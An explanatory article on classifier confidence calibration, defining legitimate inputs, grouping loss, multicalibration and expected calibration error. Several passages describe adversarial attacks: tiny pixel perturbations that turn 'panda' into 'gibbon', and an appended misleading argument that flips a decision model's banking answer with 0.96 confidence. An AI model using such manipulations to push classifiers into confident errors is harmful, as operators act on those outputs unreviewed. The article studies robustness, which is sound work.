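# Calibration of a classifier's confidence on all legitimate inputs, and its relation to adversarial robustness

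## What a classifier's confidence is, and which inputs are legitimate

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that read handwritten postcodes or sort support requests by urgency. Nearly all classifiers now learn from examples. A developer collects labelled inputs, adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the labels, and then measures how often it is right on a *test set* of labelled examples not used in training.

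Most classifiers return a label and a *confidence*, which is the probability the classifier assigns to that label being correct. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Researchers would like to know whether a classifier can be calibrated on every input it ought to handle, including unusual ones, and whether an attacker could still get such a classifier to give wrong answers with high confidence. Both questions depend on which inputs a classifier ought to handle, which is hard to define.

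### From scores to a decision

A classifier with K possible labels first computes K scores, one per label. A score can be any number, and a higher one means a better fit. To turn scores into probabilities, most classifiers apply a formula called *softmax*, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

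Suppose a shop's classifier sorts messages into refund, delivery and account, and gives one message the scores 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by the total gives 0.844 for refund, 0.114 for delivery and 0.042 for account, so the classifier predicts "refund" with confidence 0.84.

Doubling the scores to 6, 2 and 0 leaves the ranking and the answer unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98. A classifier's confidence can therefore be far too high or too low without any change in its accuracy, because nothing in the formula ties the probabilities to how often the answers are right. Softmax also divides all the probability among the listed labels, even when none of them fits. If someone sends the shop a job application by mistake, the probabilities for refund, delivery and account still add up to 1, so the highest cannot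 be below one third.

The operator, the person or organisation that runs the classifier, usually applies a threshold τ to the confidence. If the confidence is at or above τ, the software acts on the label. If it is below τ, the classifier *abstains*, meaning it returns no answer, and a person usually takes over. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes a Microsoft document-reading service that reports a confidence for each extracted field, which helps a team decide what to review by hand.

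*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the standard rule for choosing τ. If acting on a wrong label costs c and acting on a right one gains b, acting at least breaks even on average when the probability of being right is at least c / (c + b), so τ should be set to that value. When an unwarranted refund costs nine times what a correct automatic refund saves, τ should be 0.9. The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. If only six in ten answers with confidence 0.9 are right, ten automatic refunds bring six gains of 1 and four losses of 9, a net loss of 30, where the operator expected to break even. A wrong answer with confidence at or above τ is a *confident error*. These errors are the costly ones because the software acts on them before anyone reviews them.

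In 2026, *decision models* make many such decisions. They choose among options supplied with the question and return a probability for each. The best known is Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI. Microsoft has released a rival, which *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes as built for routing, classification, prioritization, verification and workflow control. Software typically carries out the choices whose probability exceeds a threshold and sends the rest to a person. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a banking example in which the software approves a transfer when the probability is above 0.9 and defers when it is below 0.5.

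### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make the classifier err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, stress that the attacker's intention defines it. The input itself need not be special in any way.

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). For every pixel value in a photograph, the researchers worked out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would push GoogLeNet, an image classifier, towards a mistake. They then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures.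 Each change has little effect on its own, but there are a great many of them and they all push the scores the same way.

The size of the allowed change is the *perturbation radius*, written ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep to

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left-hand side stands for the largest change to any single value. (Other measures of distance add up the changes over the whole image, so a radius means little until one knows the measure.) In the panda example ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, a set of tests for decision models, allowed 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

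The largest radius that leaves a picture undamaged depends on the kind of picture. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is plain ink or plain background, Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius as large as 0.25, and people could still read the digits easily. At that radius, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% on those errors. For the average to be that high, at least three quarters of the errors must have had confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would not have rejected them.

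In text, an adversary can add words instead of changing pixels. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a bank customer asks how many disposable virtual cards a person can make per day, and Jev has to pick whether a complete answer must contain a limit, a balance, a location or a refund. Jev correctly picked "limit" with confidence 1.00. Hu and colleagues then added a bad argument to the end of the customer's message. The argument was roughly that the answer must be a number, that the number of cards depends on the account balance, and that the direct answer is therefore the balance. Jev switched to "balance" with confidence between 0.96 and 0.97, although the customer's question was unchanged and the added text contained no instruction to the model.

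No ε applies here, so researchers replace the limit on distance with a condition on meaning. Hu and colleagues count an altered request only if a careful human would still give the original answer, and Lan and colleagues require an edit to preserve the meaning that matters for the task. When Lan and colleagues counted every edit that overturned a correct decision, Jev failed on 69.7% of the questions it had first got right. The figure fell to 36.6% when they counted only the edits after which two other language models both still answered correctly. So nearly half of the apparent failures may have occurred because the edit changed the right answer or made it unclear.

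Attackers also differ in what they may submit, and Gilmer and colleagues sort them on that basis. The most restricted attacker is given an input and may make only changes that no person could detect, which is the case a small ε describes. A less restricted one may change the input visibly as long as the content survives, like someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past an automatic filter. Others may submit anything that looks real, anything with a required content (such as any picture of a cat), or anything at all. As the restrictions loosen, it becomes less clear that the classifier should have an answer for the input.

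### Three ways to define a legitimate input

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, asked whether a developer should make promises about only "naturally occurring" inputs or about arbitrary and degenerate ones as well. They compared classifiers with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Many compilers have undefined behaviour on some inputs, which means that the language definition sets no requirements there and a strange result is not a bug. The developer of a classifier could also leave behaviour on some inputs undefined. But the developer of a photograph classifier usually has only a collection of photographs, with no equivalent of the language definition that identifies a compiler's undefined cases.

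Goodfellow and Papernot use the term "legal inputs" for everything the developer wants the classifier to get right, and they observe that this set is often much larger than the test set. Nobody can list all these inputs, because nobody can foresee every future input. Even one known input has too many small variations to test. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible versions has about 71,800 digits, and a person would give them all the same label. Testing samples only a few of these versions, so it can establish that at least n inputs cause failure, but a guarantee against attackers requires knowing that at most n do.

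If the legitimate inputs cannot be listed, they have to be defined another way. Statisticians would probably call an input legitimate when it comes from the distribution of inputs that the classifier receives in use. This definition suits calibration well, because calibration is a claim about how often answers are right, and that frequency depends on the distribution. It is much less helpful for deciding whether a particular input is legitimate. Goodfellow and colleagues placed adversarial images among the points that have low probability under the data distribution, which suggests excluding inputs below some probability cut-off. But many non-adversarial inputs are improbable too. And once attackers start using the service, their inputs are part of the distribution.

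A different approach relies on human judgement. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) planned a contest between attackers and defenders. They had several people label each image as a bird, as a bicycle, or as "ambiguous / not obvious", and kept only the images that everyone agreed were obviously one or the other. This rule doesn't depend on a distribution or a radius, and they intended it to apply to any image, including ones an attacker makes from scratch. A classifier may abstain on an attacker's image, but it makes a "confident mistake" if it returns one label when the judges unanimously give the other.

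Unanimity is a demanding standard, and it gets stricter as judges are added. If each judge independently gives the obvious label 99 times in 100, ten judges all agree on about 90% of the images. At 95 times in 100, they all agree on about 60%. Judges can also all be wrong, since camouflage and disguise work on people too, as Gilmer and colleagues note. For some tasks, human agreement is irrelevant. Lan and colleagues include questions about whether a market price will rise or fall, and the later price determines the right answer regardless of what the judges think.

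The operator can instead write a specification that states which inputs the classifier must handle and what counts as a right answer. A post office might specify any handwritten digit on an envelope, and a shop any message from a customer. A specification can deliberately include unclear inputs. Hu and colleagues do something similar in their test set, where the reference answer to 56 of the 862 questions is a range of acceptable values because the text does not settle one exact probability or level. But an operator can later change the specification to exclude an embarrassing failure. A computer also cannot reliably check whether an input fits a description like "any handwritten digit", since a program that could do so would already have solved much of the classification problem.

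### Five test cases

The three definitions agree on ordinary inputs, and the differences show up at the edges.

| Case | Comes from the distribution met in use? | Do judges label it unanimously? | Falls within the operator's specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly perturbed photograph | Almost never, unless attackers count as users | Yes | Yes, if the specification goes by what the picture shows |
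| Digit that could be a 1 or a 7 | Yes | No | Yes, if the operator wants unclear digits read |
| Image of pure noise | Only through a fault | No | No, unless "none of these" is an option |
| Rare but genuine case | Yes, very seldom | Depends on their expertise | Yes |
| Complaint with a sentence added to sway the decision | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The correct label for the perturbed photograph of a panda is still "panda", and a classifier should give it about the same confidence as the original. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no rational reason to treat two images differently when the difference between them is too small for an 8-bit file to record. For larger perturbations, the argument has to rest on human judgment. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that researchers usually choose small perturbation radii because human observers agree that every image within them has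 the same class. The region in which the label stays constant is presumably larger and less regular in shape.

The right confidence for the digit depends on what counts as a right answer. The writer intended either a 1 or a 7, but readers cannot tell which from the ink. If 60 of 100 readers see a 7 and 40 see a 1, a classifier judged against readers should put about 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 1. If it is judged against writers' intentions instead, and writers of such shapes mean 7 in 80% of cases, it should put 0.8 on 7. An operator has to choose between these standards, but 0.99 is wrong under either, even when the writer did mean a 7. The digit is an *ambiguous input*, one on which well-informed people disagree about the label, so the unanimity rule excludes it. That rule suits a contest about blatant mistakes but is a poor fit for studying confidence, because a probability is most useful to the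 operator on ambiguous inputs. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the restriction, noting that a classifier free of confident mistakes may be possible only for unambiguous tasks.

Pure noise is an *out-of-scope input* for a digit classifier because none of the ten digits is a right answer. The lowest confidence that softmax allows here is 0.1, with the probability spread evenly. Even this is too high, since an answer with confidence 0.1 should be right one time in ten and on noise it is never right, so the classifier should abstain. In practice, classifiers often report high confidence on unrecognisable images. Whether an input is in scope also depends on the available labels. If the operator adds "none of these" to the list, noise becomes a legitimate input with an obvious answer, which a good classifier should give with confidence near 1.

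A photograph of a giant panda with a brown and white coat is a rare but genuine input, since some pandas do have this colouring. The right answer is "panda". Lay judges might disagree about whether it shows a panda or a bear where zoologists would not, so the result of the unanimity rule depends on who the judges are. If such pictures make up one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing even one, and how the classifier treats them barely affects the average over all inputs. They are also the main difficulty for any cut-off on probability, because a cut-off strict enough to exclude the perturbed panda is likely to exclude the brown one too.

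The right confidence on the brown panda is harder to state than the right answer, because it depends on what the classifier could have learned as well as on the input. A classifier trained on many brown pandas should be nearly certain. One trained without them has weaker evidence, so a confidence of 0.6 may be appropriate, provided that about 60% of its answers at that confidence on comparable pictures are right.

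The last case is a complaint to the shop, which allows refunds for thirty days. A customer reports a cracked screen three months after delivery and adds that any reasonable company would treat this as a refund. That remark is not evidence about the policy, so it changes neither the right answer nor the appropriate confidence. If the customer instead adds "your manager promised me a refund on the phone", the claim may change the right answer if true, and the classifier cannot check it. Its confidence should then drop, and a person should review the message. The two messages have a similar form, but only the second addition bears on the question. Excluding such messages from the legitimate inputs would not solve the problem, because honest customers often plead and argue, and the shop has to deal with their complaints.

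These cases favour defining a *legitimate input* as an input that the operator's specification requires the classifier to handle and that has a right answer, or a right spread of probability. Human agreement is evidence, often the best available, of what the right answer is. The unclear digit and the brown panda are legitimate, but noise is not unless the operator has provided an option for it. Adversarial inputs may or may not be legitimate. The perturbed panda and the pleading complaint are, so errors on them count as failures of the classifier.

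A specification determines whether an input, such as a brown panda, is legitimate, but not how often it will occur. The claim that answers given with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time depends on a distribution over the legitimate inputs, and an attacker who chooses which of them to send is choosing that distribution.

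## What it means to be calibrated, on average and on every group of inputs

The formal definition of calibration starts from a distribution over legitimate inputs, such as all the messages a shop receives in a year. Write Ŷ for the label a classifier gives to an input from this distribution, P̂ for its confidence in that label, and Y for the right label. (On an ambiguous input, such as the unclear digit, Y is random.) Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call the classifier perfectly calibrated if

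P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

where the vertical bar means "among the inputs for which". No real classifier meets this condition exactly, and researchers usually summarise the shortfall as the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

### The top answer, each class and the whole list

The condition of Guo and colleagues concerns only the label with the highest probability. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the limits of this using a classifier that might guide a self-driving car by sorting images into "no creature", "person" and "animal". Suppose it gives a certain kind of scene the probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1, but 90% of such scenes are empty and 10% contain a person. The top answer, "no creature", is right exactly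 as often as the classifier's confidence implies, but a car that relied on the other two probabilities would prepare for an animal and rule out a pedestrian.

A different definition covers each class. If Sₖ is the probability the classifier gives to label k, whether or not it is the highest, then

P(Y = k | Sₖ = s) = s for every label k and every s

The camera classifier fails this test, because people appear in 10% of the scenes where it gives "person" a probability of 0. The strictest definition covers the whole list of probabilities S = (S₁, …, S_K) at once:

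P(Y = k | S = s) = sₖ for every label k and every list s

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the usual names for three kinds of calibration: confidence (or top-label) calibration, class-wise calibration, and multiclass calibration, which is also called joint, canonical or strong calibration.

Only the last of these implies the others. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) constructs 40 inputs on which a classifier is calibrated for each class but not for its top answer. Label 1 gets probability 0.4 on twenty of the inputs and is correct for eight of them, as it should be. On ten of those twenty, another label has probability 0.6, so the classifier answers with that label instead. On the other ten, it answers with label 1 and is right only three times. Over all the answers it gives with confidence 0.4, the classifier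 is right 35% of the time rather than 40%. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-label classifier that passes both of the weaker tests but fails the strictest one.

Both papers treat the three definitions as equivalent when there are only two labels, but the top-answer version is weaker even then. For example, a spam filter might answer "spam" and "not spam" equally often with confidence 0.8, and be right 90% of the time when it answers "spam" but 70% of the time when it answers "not spam". It meets the top-answer definition at that confidence because it is right 80% of the time on average.

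The strictest definition is rarely practical because it requires measuring label frequencies for every list of probabilities the classifier can output. With ten labels and every probability rounded to a tenth, there are 92,378 possible lists but only ten possible values of the top confidence. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) says researchers turned to weaker definitions because the strictest one needs so much data. The top-answer version is also the one that matters for a threshold τ, since the operator compares τ only with the top confidence.

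(Learning theorists use the word for something else: Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, call a training loss calibrated if nearly minimising it at an input also nearly minimises the loss one really cares about.)

### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose 50% of the shop's messages are about refunds, 30% about deliveries and 20% about accounts. A program that ignores the message and always returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is calibrated under all three definitions. It answers "refund" every time with confidence 0.5 and is right half the time.

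Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that, for any summary of the input, however crude, a classifier is calibrated if it reports the true label frequencies among inputs with the same summary. A summary that is the same for every input gives the base-rate program above, while one that keeps every detail gives the best possible classifier. Both are calibrated, so calibration is useful only alongside some measure of how informative the classifier's predictions are. An accurate classifier can also be miscalibrated, as the example of doubled scores showed.

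### Errors that cancel

Suppose a classifier that is both informative and calibrated gives confidence 0.8 to two equally large groups of photographs, one taken by day and one by night. It is right on 95% of the day photographs and 65% of the night ones. Overall it is right on 80%, so it satisfies the definition, but its confidence is 15 points too low by day and 15 points too high by night.

Suppose a wrong answer costs the operator four times what a right one gains. The break-even threshold is then 0.8, and the software acts on all these photographs. Every 100 day photographs bring 95 gains of 1 and 5 losses of 4, a profit of 75. Every 100 night photographs bring 65 gains of 1 and 35 losses of 4, a loss of 75. The profit and loss cancel as long as the two groups are the same size, but someone who sends only night photographs loses the operator an average of 0.75 per photograph.

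The imbalance can be much worse. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a cancer classifier that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a set of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The set could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about prediction intervals, and it also applies to confidence. If 95% of the answers given with confidence 0.95 are right, the wrong ones may all fall in a single group that makes up 5% of the inputs, on which the classifier always fails.

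Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure the hidden part with a decomposition that statisticians already had. Score each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and average the squared difference between this score and the confidence. The result splits into three terms:

squared error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

For the photographs this is 0.16 = 0 + 0.0225 + 0.1375, if accuracy depends only on whether it is day or night. The *grouping loss*, 0.15² = 0.0225, is the variance of true accuracy among inputs with the same confidence. The irreducible loss, 0.1375, would remain even if the classifier reported 0.95 by day and 0.65 by night.

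In practice nobody knows the true accuracy on each input, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide inputs with similar confidence into regions and compare the accuracy in each. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because it misses differences within a region. They found grouping loss in trained vision and language networks, notably when the inputs differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models, where overconfidence on some inputs can also cancel underconfidence on others with the same score.

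### Calibration in each domain

The natural remedy is to require calibration on each group separately. The simplest groups are the ones in which the data already arrive, such as the hospitals that supplied a set of patient records. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, call these *domains* or environments. For a classifier f that returns a probability of illness, with Y = 1 for patients who are ill, they require

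P(Y = 1 | f(X) = α, E = e) = α for every training domain e and every α that f returns there

Wald and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns certain patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, when 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. They would suspect this classifier of relying on a *spurious cue*, a feature whose connection with the label changes from place to place. The marks that technicians put on X-rays are such a cue, but signs of infection in the lungs are not, because the disease looks the same everywhere.

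A small calculation shows how a spurious cue disturbs calibration. Suppose half the patients in every hospital are ill, and the classifier adds up two measurements, one of infection and one of the markings. Among the ill and among the healthy, each measurement is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance 1, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The infection measurement is 1 higher on average in ill patients at every hospital. The markings are 1 higher on average in ill patients at hospital A, and no higher at hospital B. If z is the sum, counted from the midpoint between ill and healthy patients, Bayes' rule gives

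log-odds of illness = z × (total gap in averages) / (total variance)

This comes to z × 2/2 = z at hospital A and z × 1/2 = z/2 at hospital B. A patient with z = 2 is ill with probability 0.88 at A and 0.73 at B, so no single confidence is right for both. If the classifier ignores the markings, the ratio is 1/1 at both hospitals, and the same confidence is right for both.

Two hospitals may not be enough to expose the cue. At a hospital C where the markings had a gap of 2 and a variance of 2, the ratio would be 3/3, the same as at A, and a classifier that used the markings would be calibrated at both. Wald and colleagues prove that coincidences like this cannot persist over enough varied domains. Their theorem has the following conditions:

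- The classifier is linear, meaning that it applies a fixed invertible function to a weighted sum of the features.
- Given the label, the features are Gaussian. The stable ones have the same distribution in every domain, while the d spurious ones may change their averages and covariances. The share of each label is the same everywhere.
- The classifier is calibrated on more than 2d training domains, and these lie in *general position*. If domain i has gap μᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ in its spurious features, the vectors (Σᵢx + μᵢ, 1) must span d + 1 dimensions for every nonzero x.

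Under these conditions the classifier puts zero weight on all the spurious features, so it is calibrated in every other domain of the same family, including ones where the cue's correlation with the label is reversed. The general position condition excludes pairs like A and C, but almost all possible sets of domains satisfy it.

The result gives a reason to hope that calibration in many places protects a classifier in unfamiliar ones, but most uses are far from meeting its conditions. Deep networks are not linear in their inputs, and a classifier with a thousand spurious features would need to be calibrated at more than two thousand hospitals. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the classifier is useful. A program that always returns the share of ill patients is calibrated in every domain, even though it puts zero weight on every feature.

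### Multicalibration and its repair algorithm

Unlike hospitals, many groups that matter overlap. A classifier can be calibrated on night photographs and on panda photographs without being calibrated on night photographs of pandas. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score that may be too high for one group of patients and too low for another, where the groups include older patients, patients of a particular clinic, and older patients of that clinic. Correcting the score separately for each group fails because a patient in two groups would get two different scores.

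Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced *multicalibration* to deal with this. Their concern was discrimination. A lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying can be calibrated on that community, while turning away all the members who would have repaid. Their definition needs a collection C of groups and a tolerance α. Write p*ᵢ for the true probability of the outcome for input i, and S_v for the members of group S that receive the prediction v. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every v,

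| v − (average of p*ᵢ over S_v) | ≤ α

after setting aside at most a fraction α of each group. The exemption is there because some of the sets S_v are too small to check. To apply the definition to a classifier's confidence, take "the answer is right" as the outcome.

The collection cannot contain every possible group, because one possible group is all the inputs this classifier gets wrong. Calibration on that group and all others would require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues include only groups that a program of limited complexity can recognise from the input, for example by a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. Each group must also make up at least a fraction γ of all inputs. Adding more groups to the collection strengthens the guarantee.

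They also give an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated predictor from labelled examples:

1. Start with the prediction 1/2 for every input.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ. For each group and each interval, collect the members of the group whose predictions lie in that interval. Skip the set if it contains less than a fraction αλ of the group.
3. Compare the average prediction v̄ in the set with r, the frequency of the outcome as estimated from the labelled examples.
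4. If the gap is too large, add r − v̄ to the prediction of every member of the set, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. A true gap above α always leads to a correction, and one below α/2 never does.
5. Repeat until no set needs correcting, then replace the predictions in each interval by their average.

Suppose that at some stage of the algorithm, 1,000 day photographs and 1,000 night photographs all have the prediction 0.8. The tolerance is 0.05, and the collection contains two groups, "all photographs" and "night photographs". For the night group, v̄ is 0.8 and r is 0.65, so the algorithm lowers these predictions by 0.15, to 0.65. When it returns to the group of all photographs, the interval around 0.8 contains only day photographs, and the classifier is right on 95% of them. The algorithm therefore raises their predictions by 0.15, to 0.95. The day photographs get the right confidence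 even though they were never a group in the collection.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the process ends, even though correcting one group can miscalibrate another that overlaps it. They track the sum of squared differences between the predictions and the true probabilities. If accuracy is uniform within each half, this sum is 2,000 × 0.15² = 45 before the two corrections above, 22.5 after the first and 0 after the second. In general, with N inputs, each correction lowers the sum by at least α³λγN/16. Since the sum cannot exceed N, the algorithm makes at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections.

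By the same argument, multicalibration does little harm to accuracy, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the truth. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is larger by less than 6α, if at all.

### The cost in data and computation

The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups require about twice as many examples as a thousand. The number grows much faster as the allowed error shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about ε⁻³ examples are necessary and sufficient to bring the calibration error on every group, weighted by the group's size, below ε. Plain calibration takes about ε⁻², and the original multicalibration algorithm, by the same measure, about ε⁻⁷. For ε = 0.05,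 ignoring constants and logarithms, plain calibration takes 400 examples, and multicalibration takes 8,000 with the best method and 1.28 billion with the original one.

Plain calibration is easy to achieve because a program can estimate the base rate and return it for every input. A similar method works for a few groups. Any g groups divide the inputs into at most 2^g cells, and a program can return the observed frequency in each cell. But 20 groups can produce more than a million cells.

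Computation is a separate obstacle, because the repair algorithm checks every group in turn, which takes too long for a collection such as all small decision trees. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that avoiding this exhaustive check is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that matches noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the collection matches them well. If a fast routine for finding the best-matching group is available, as Okoroafor assumes, about d/ε³ examples suffice, where d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many ways the collection can divide up the inputs. For d = 400 and ε = 0.05, that is 3.2 million examples, compared with 168,000 for a method with unlimited computing time.

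Okoroafor also proves that estimating the multicalibration error of an existing predictor can be NP-hard, even for collections where the search routine is fast. In such cases there is almost certainly no fast way to estimate the error, so a regulator might find it easier to train a new multicalibrated predictor than to verify one that a company has submitted.

All these figures are for a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the top answer is right. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* that for the full list of probabilities, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of labels. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) reports an exponent of d + 2 for an average with d components. Ten labels have nine free probabilities, which suggests about ε⁻¹¹ examples, or a hundred billion at ε = 0.1. Gopalan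 and colleagues offer a requirement that needs fewer examples because it constrains a few averages on each group instead of the frequency at every predicted value. Its second-simplest form rules out one kind of overconfidence, because on each group the average squared prediction cannot exceed the average squared true probability by more than a small tolerance.

So far the inputs have come from a fixed distribution. Gupta and colleagues let an adversary choose every example instead. Their program learns the right answer after each prediction, and after T rounds its calibration error on every group is roughly √(log|C| / T), where |C| is the number of groups. With 1,000 groups and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.03. An attacker therefore cannot keep a common, listed group miscalibrated for long, as long as somebody supplies the right answers promptly. But the guarantee concerns frequencies over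 the whole history, and confident errors along the way are compatible with it. (Without such feedback, multicalibration can still carry over to some new distributions of inputs.)

### Calibration at a single input

The smallest possible group is a single input. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) ranks calibration requirements for forecasts of numerical quantities, from calibration on average, through calibration on listed groups and on every sufficiently large subset, to calibration at each individual input. It shows that a forecaster that doesn't randomise its output is calibrated at each input only if it returns exactly the true distribution there. No test on finite data can establish this, because for any forecaster that sometimes passes a given test, there is another data distribution on which it is badly miscalibrated and passes at least as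 often. A particular photograph usually appears at most once in a dataset, so the only direct evidence about it is a single label.

*On Individual Risk* (2014) observes that one could typically change the forecasts for a finite number of individuals without affecting calibration over a long sequence, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that data do not determine individual probabilities uniquely. This is one reason to doubt that a single input has a true probability. The doubt is weaker for legitimate inputs, because the operator's specification supplies a standard that the data do not. If the standard is what readers see, the unclear digit is a 7 with probability 0.6. An input with one right answer has that label with probability 1.

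At a single unambiguous input, the group has one member, so the fraction of right answers is either 1 or 0, and the classifier's confidence must equal that fraction. A right answer must have confidence 1. A wrong answer would need confidence 0, which is impossible because the highest of K probabilities is at least 1/K. A classifier that is calibrated at every unambiguous legitimate input therefore answers all of them correctly with confidence 1. With a tolerance smaller than 1/K, every answer must still be right, but the confidence can fall slightly short of 1.

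Taken literally, calibration on every legitimate input requires perfect accuracy on the unambiguous ones, so it rules out confident errors there by ruling out all errors. It also rules out reasonable uncertainty. For example, a classifier trained without any brown pandas that labels one "panda" with confidence 0.6 would fail, even though the answer is right and the low confidence is sensible.

### Never confidently wrong

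An operator who worries about attackers can keep the part of this demand that concerns wrong answers and drop the requirement of certainty on right ones. Write y(x) for the right label of an unambiguous legitimate input x. The *one-sided demand* is that

if Ŷ(x) ≠ y(x), then P̂(x) < τ, for every such x

In other words, whenever the classifier's confidence on an unambiguous legitimate input reaches the threshold, its answer is correct. This is close to the rule against confident mistakes in Brown and colleagues' contest, with the operator's specification replacing the unanimous judges. At a threshold of 0.9, the low-confidence answer about the brown panda is acceptable, and a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 would be too, because the software would pass either one to a person.

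Ordinary calibration does not imply the one-sided demand. If a calibrated classifier answers 10,000 unambiguous inputs with confidence 0.95, about 500 answers are wrong, and each violates the demand at τ = 0.9. Multicalibration limits how often such errors occur within each listed group, but it permits some in every group and gives no guarantee for groups that are very small or hard to recognise. The one-sided demand does not imply calibration either, since a classifier that is always right when its confidence is 0.9 meets the demand but is miscalibrated by ten percentage points.

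A classifier can also easily meet the demand without being useful. The shop's base-rate program never has confidence above 0.5, so at τ = 0.9 it abstains on every message and is never confidently wrong. Anyone who claims that a classifier meets the demand should therefore also report the share of legitimate inputs it answers.

Unlike calibration on average or on groups, the one-sided demand does not depend on the distribution of inputs, because it covers every unambiguous legitimate input, however rare. If a classifier met this demand, an attacker who sent only strange legitimate inputs could make the classifier abstain more often, but could not cause a confident error on any input with one right answer.

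## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, researchers run a classifier on labelled inputs, sort its answers into groups by confidence, and compare the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs and its confidence takes only three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
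|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

A *reliability diagram* plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points of a perfectly calibrated classifier all lie on the diagonal. A classifier is overconfident on groups whose points fall below the diagonal and underconfident on those above it. Here the groups at 0.95 and 0.80 lie below the diagonal and the group at 0.60 lies on it.

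The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

The last column of the table adds up to 0.045, so the confidence misses the accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average.

Few of a real classifier's answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called *bins*, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) used 15 bins of equal width, a common choice.

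The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. It is small only if the gap is small in every bin, however few answers the bin contains. But it is very sensitive to nearly empty bins. If a bin contains one answer, with confidence 0.7, and that answer is wrong, the maximum calibration error is at least 0.7.

### Scores that also reward discrimination

If the classifier in the table gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.79, its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall to zero. But its confidence would be as uninformative as that of the shop's base-rate program. ECE does not penalise this, so researchers usually report it with a score that does.

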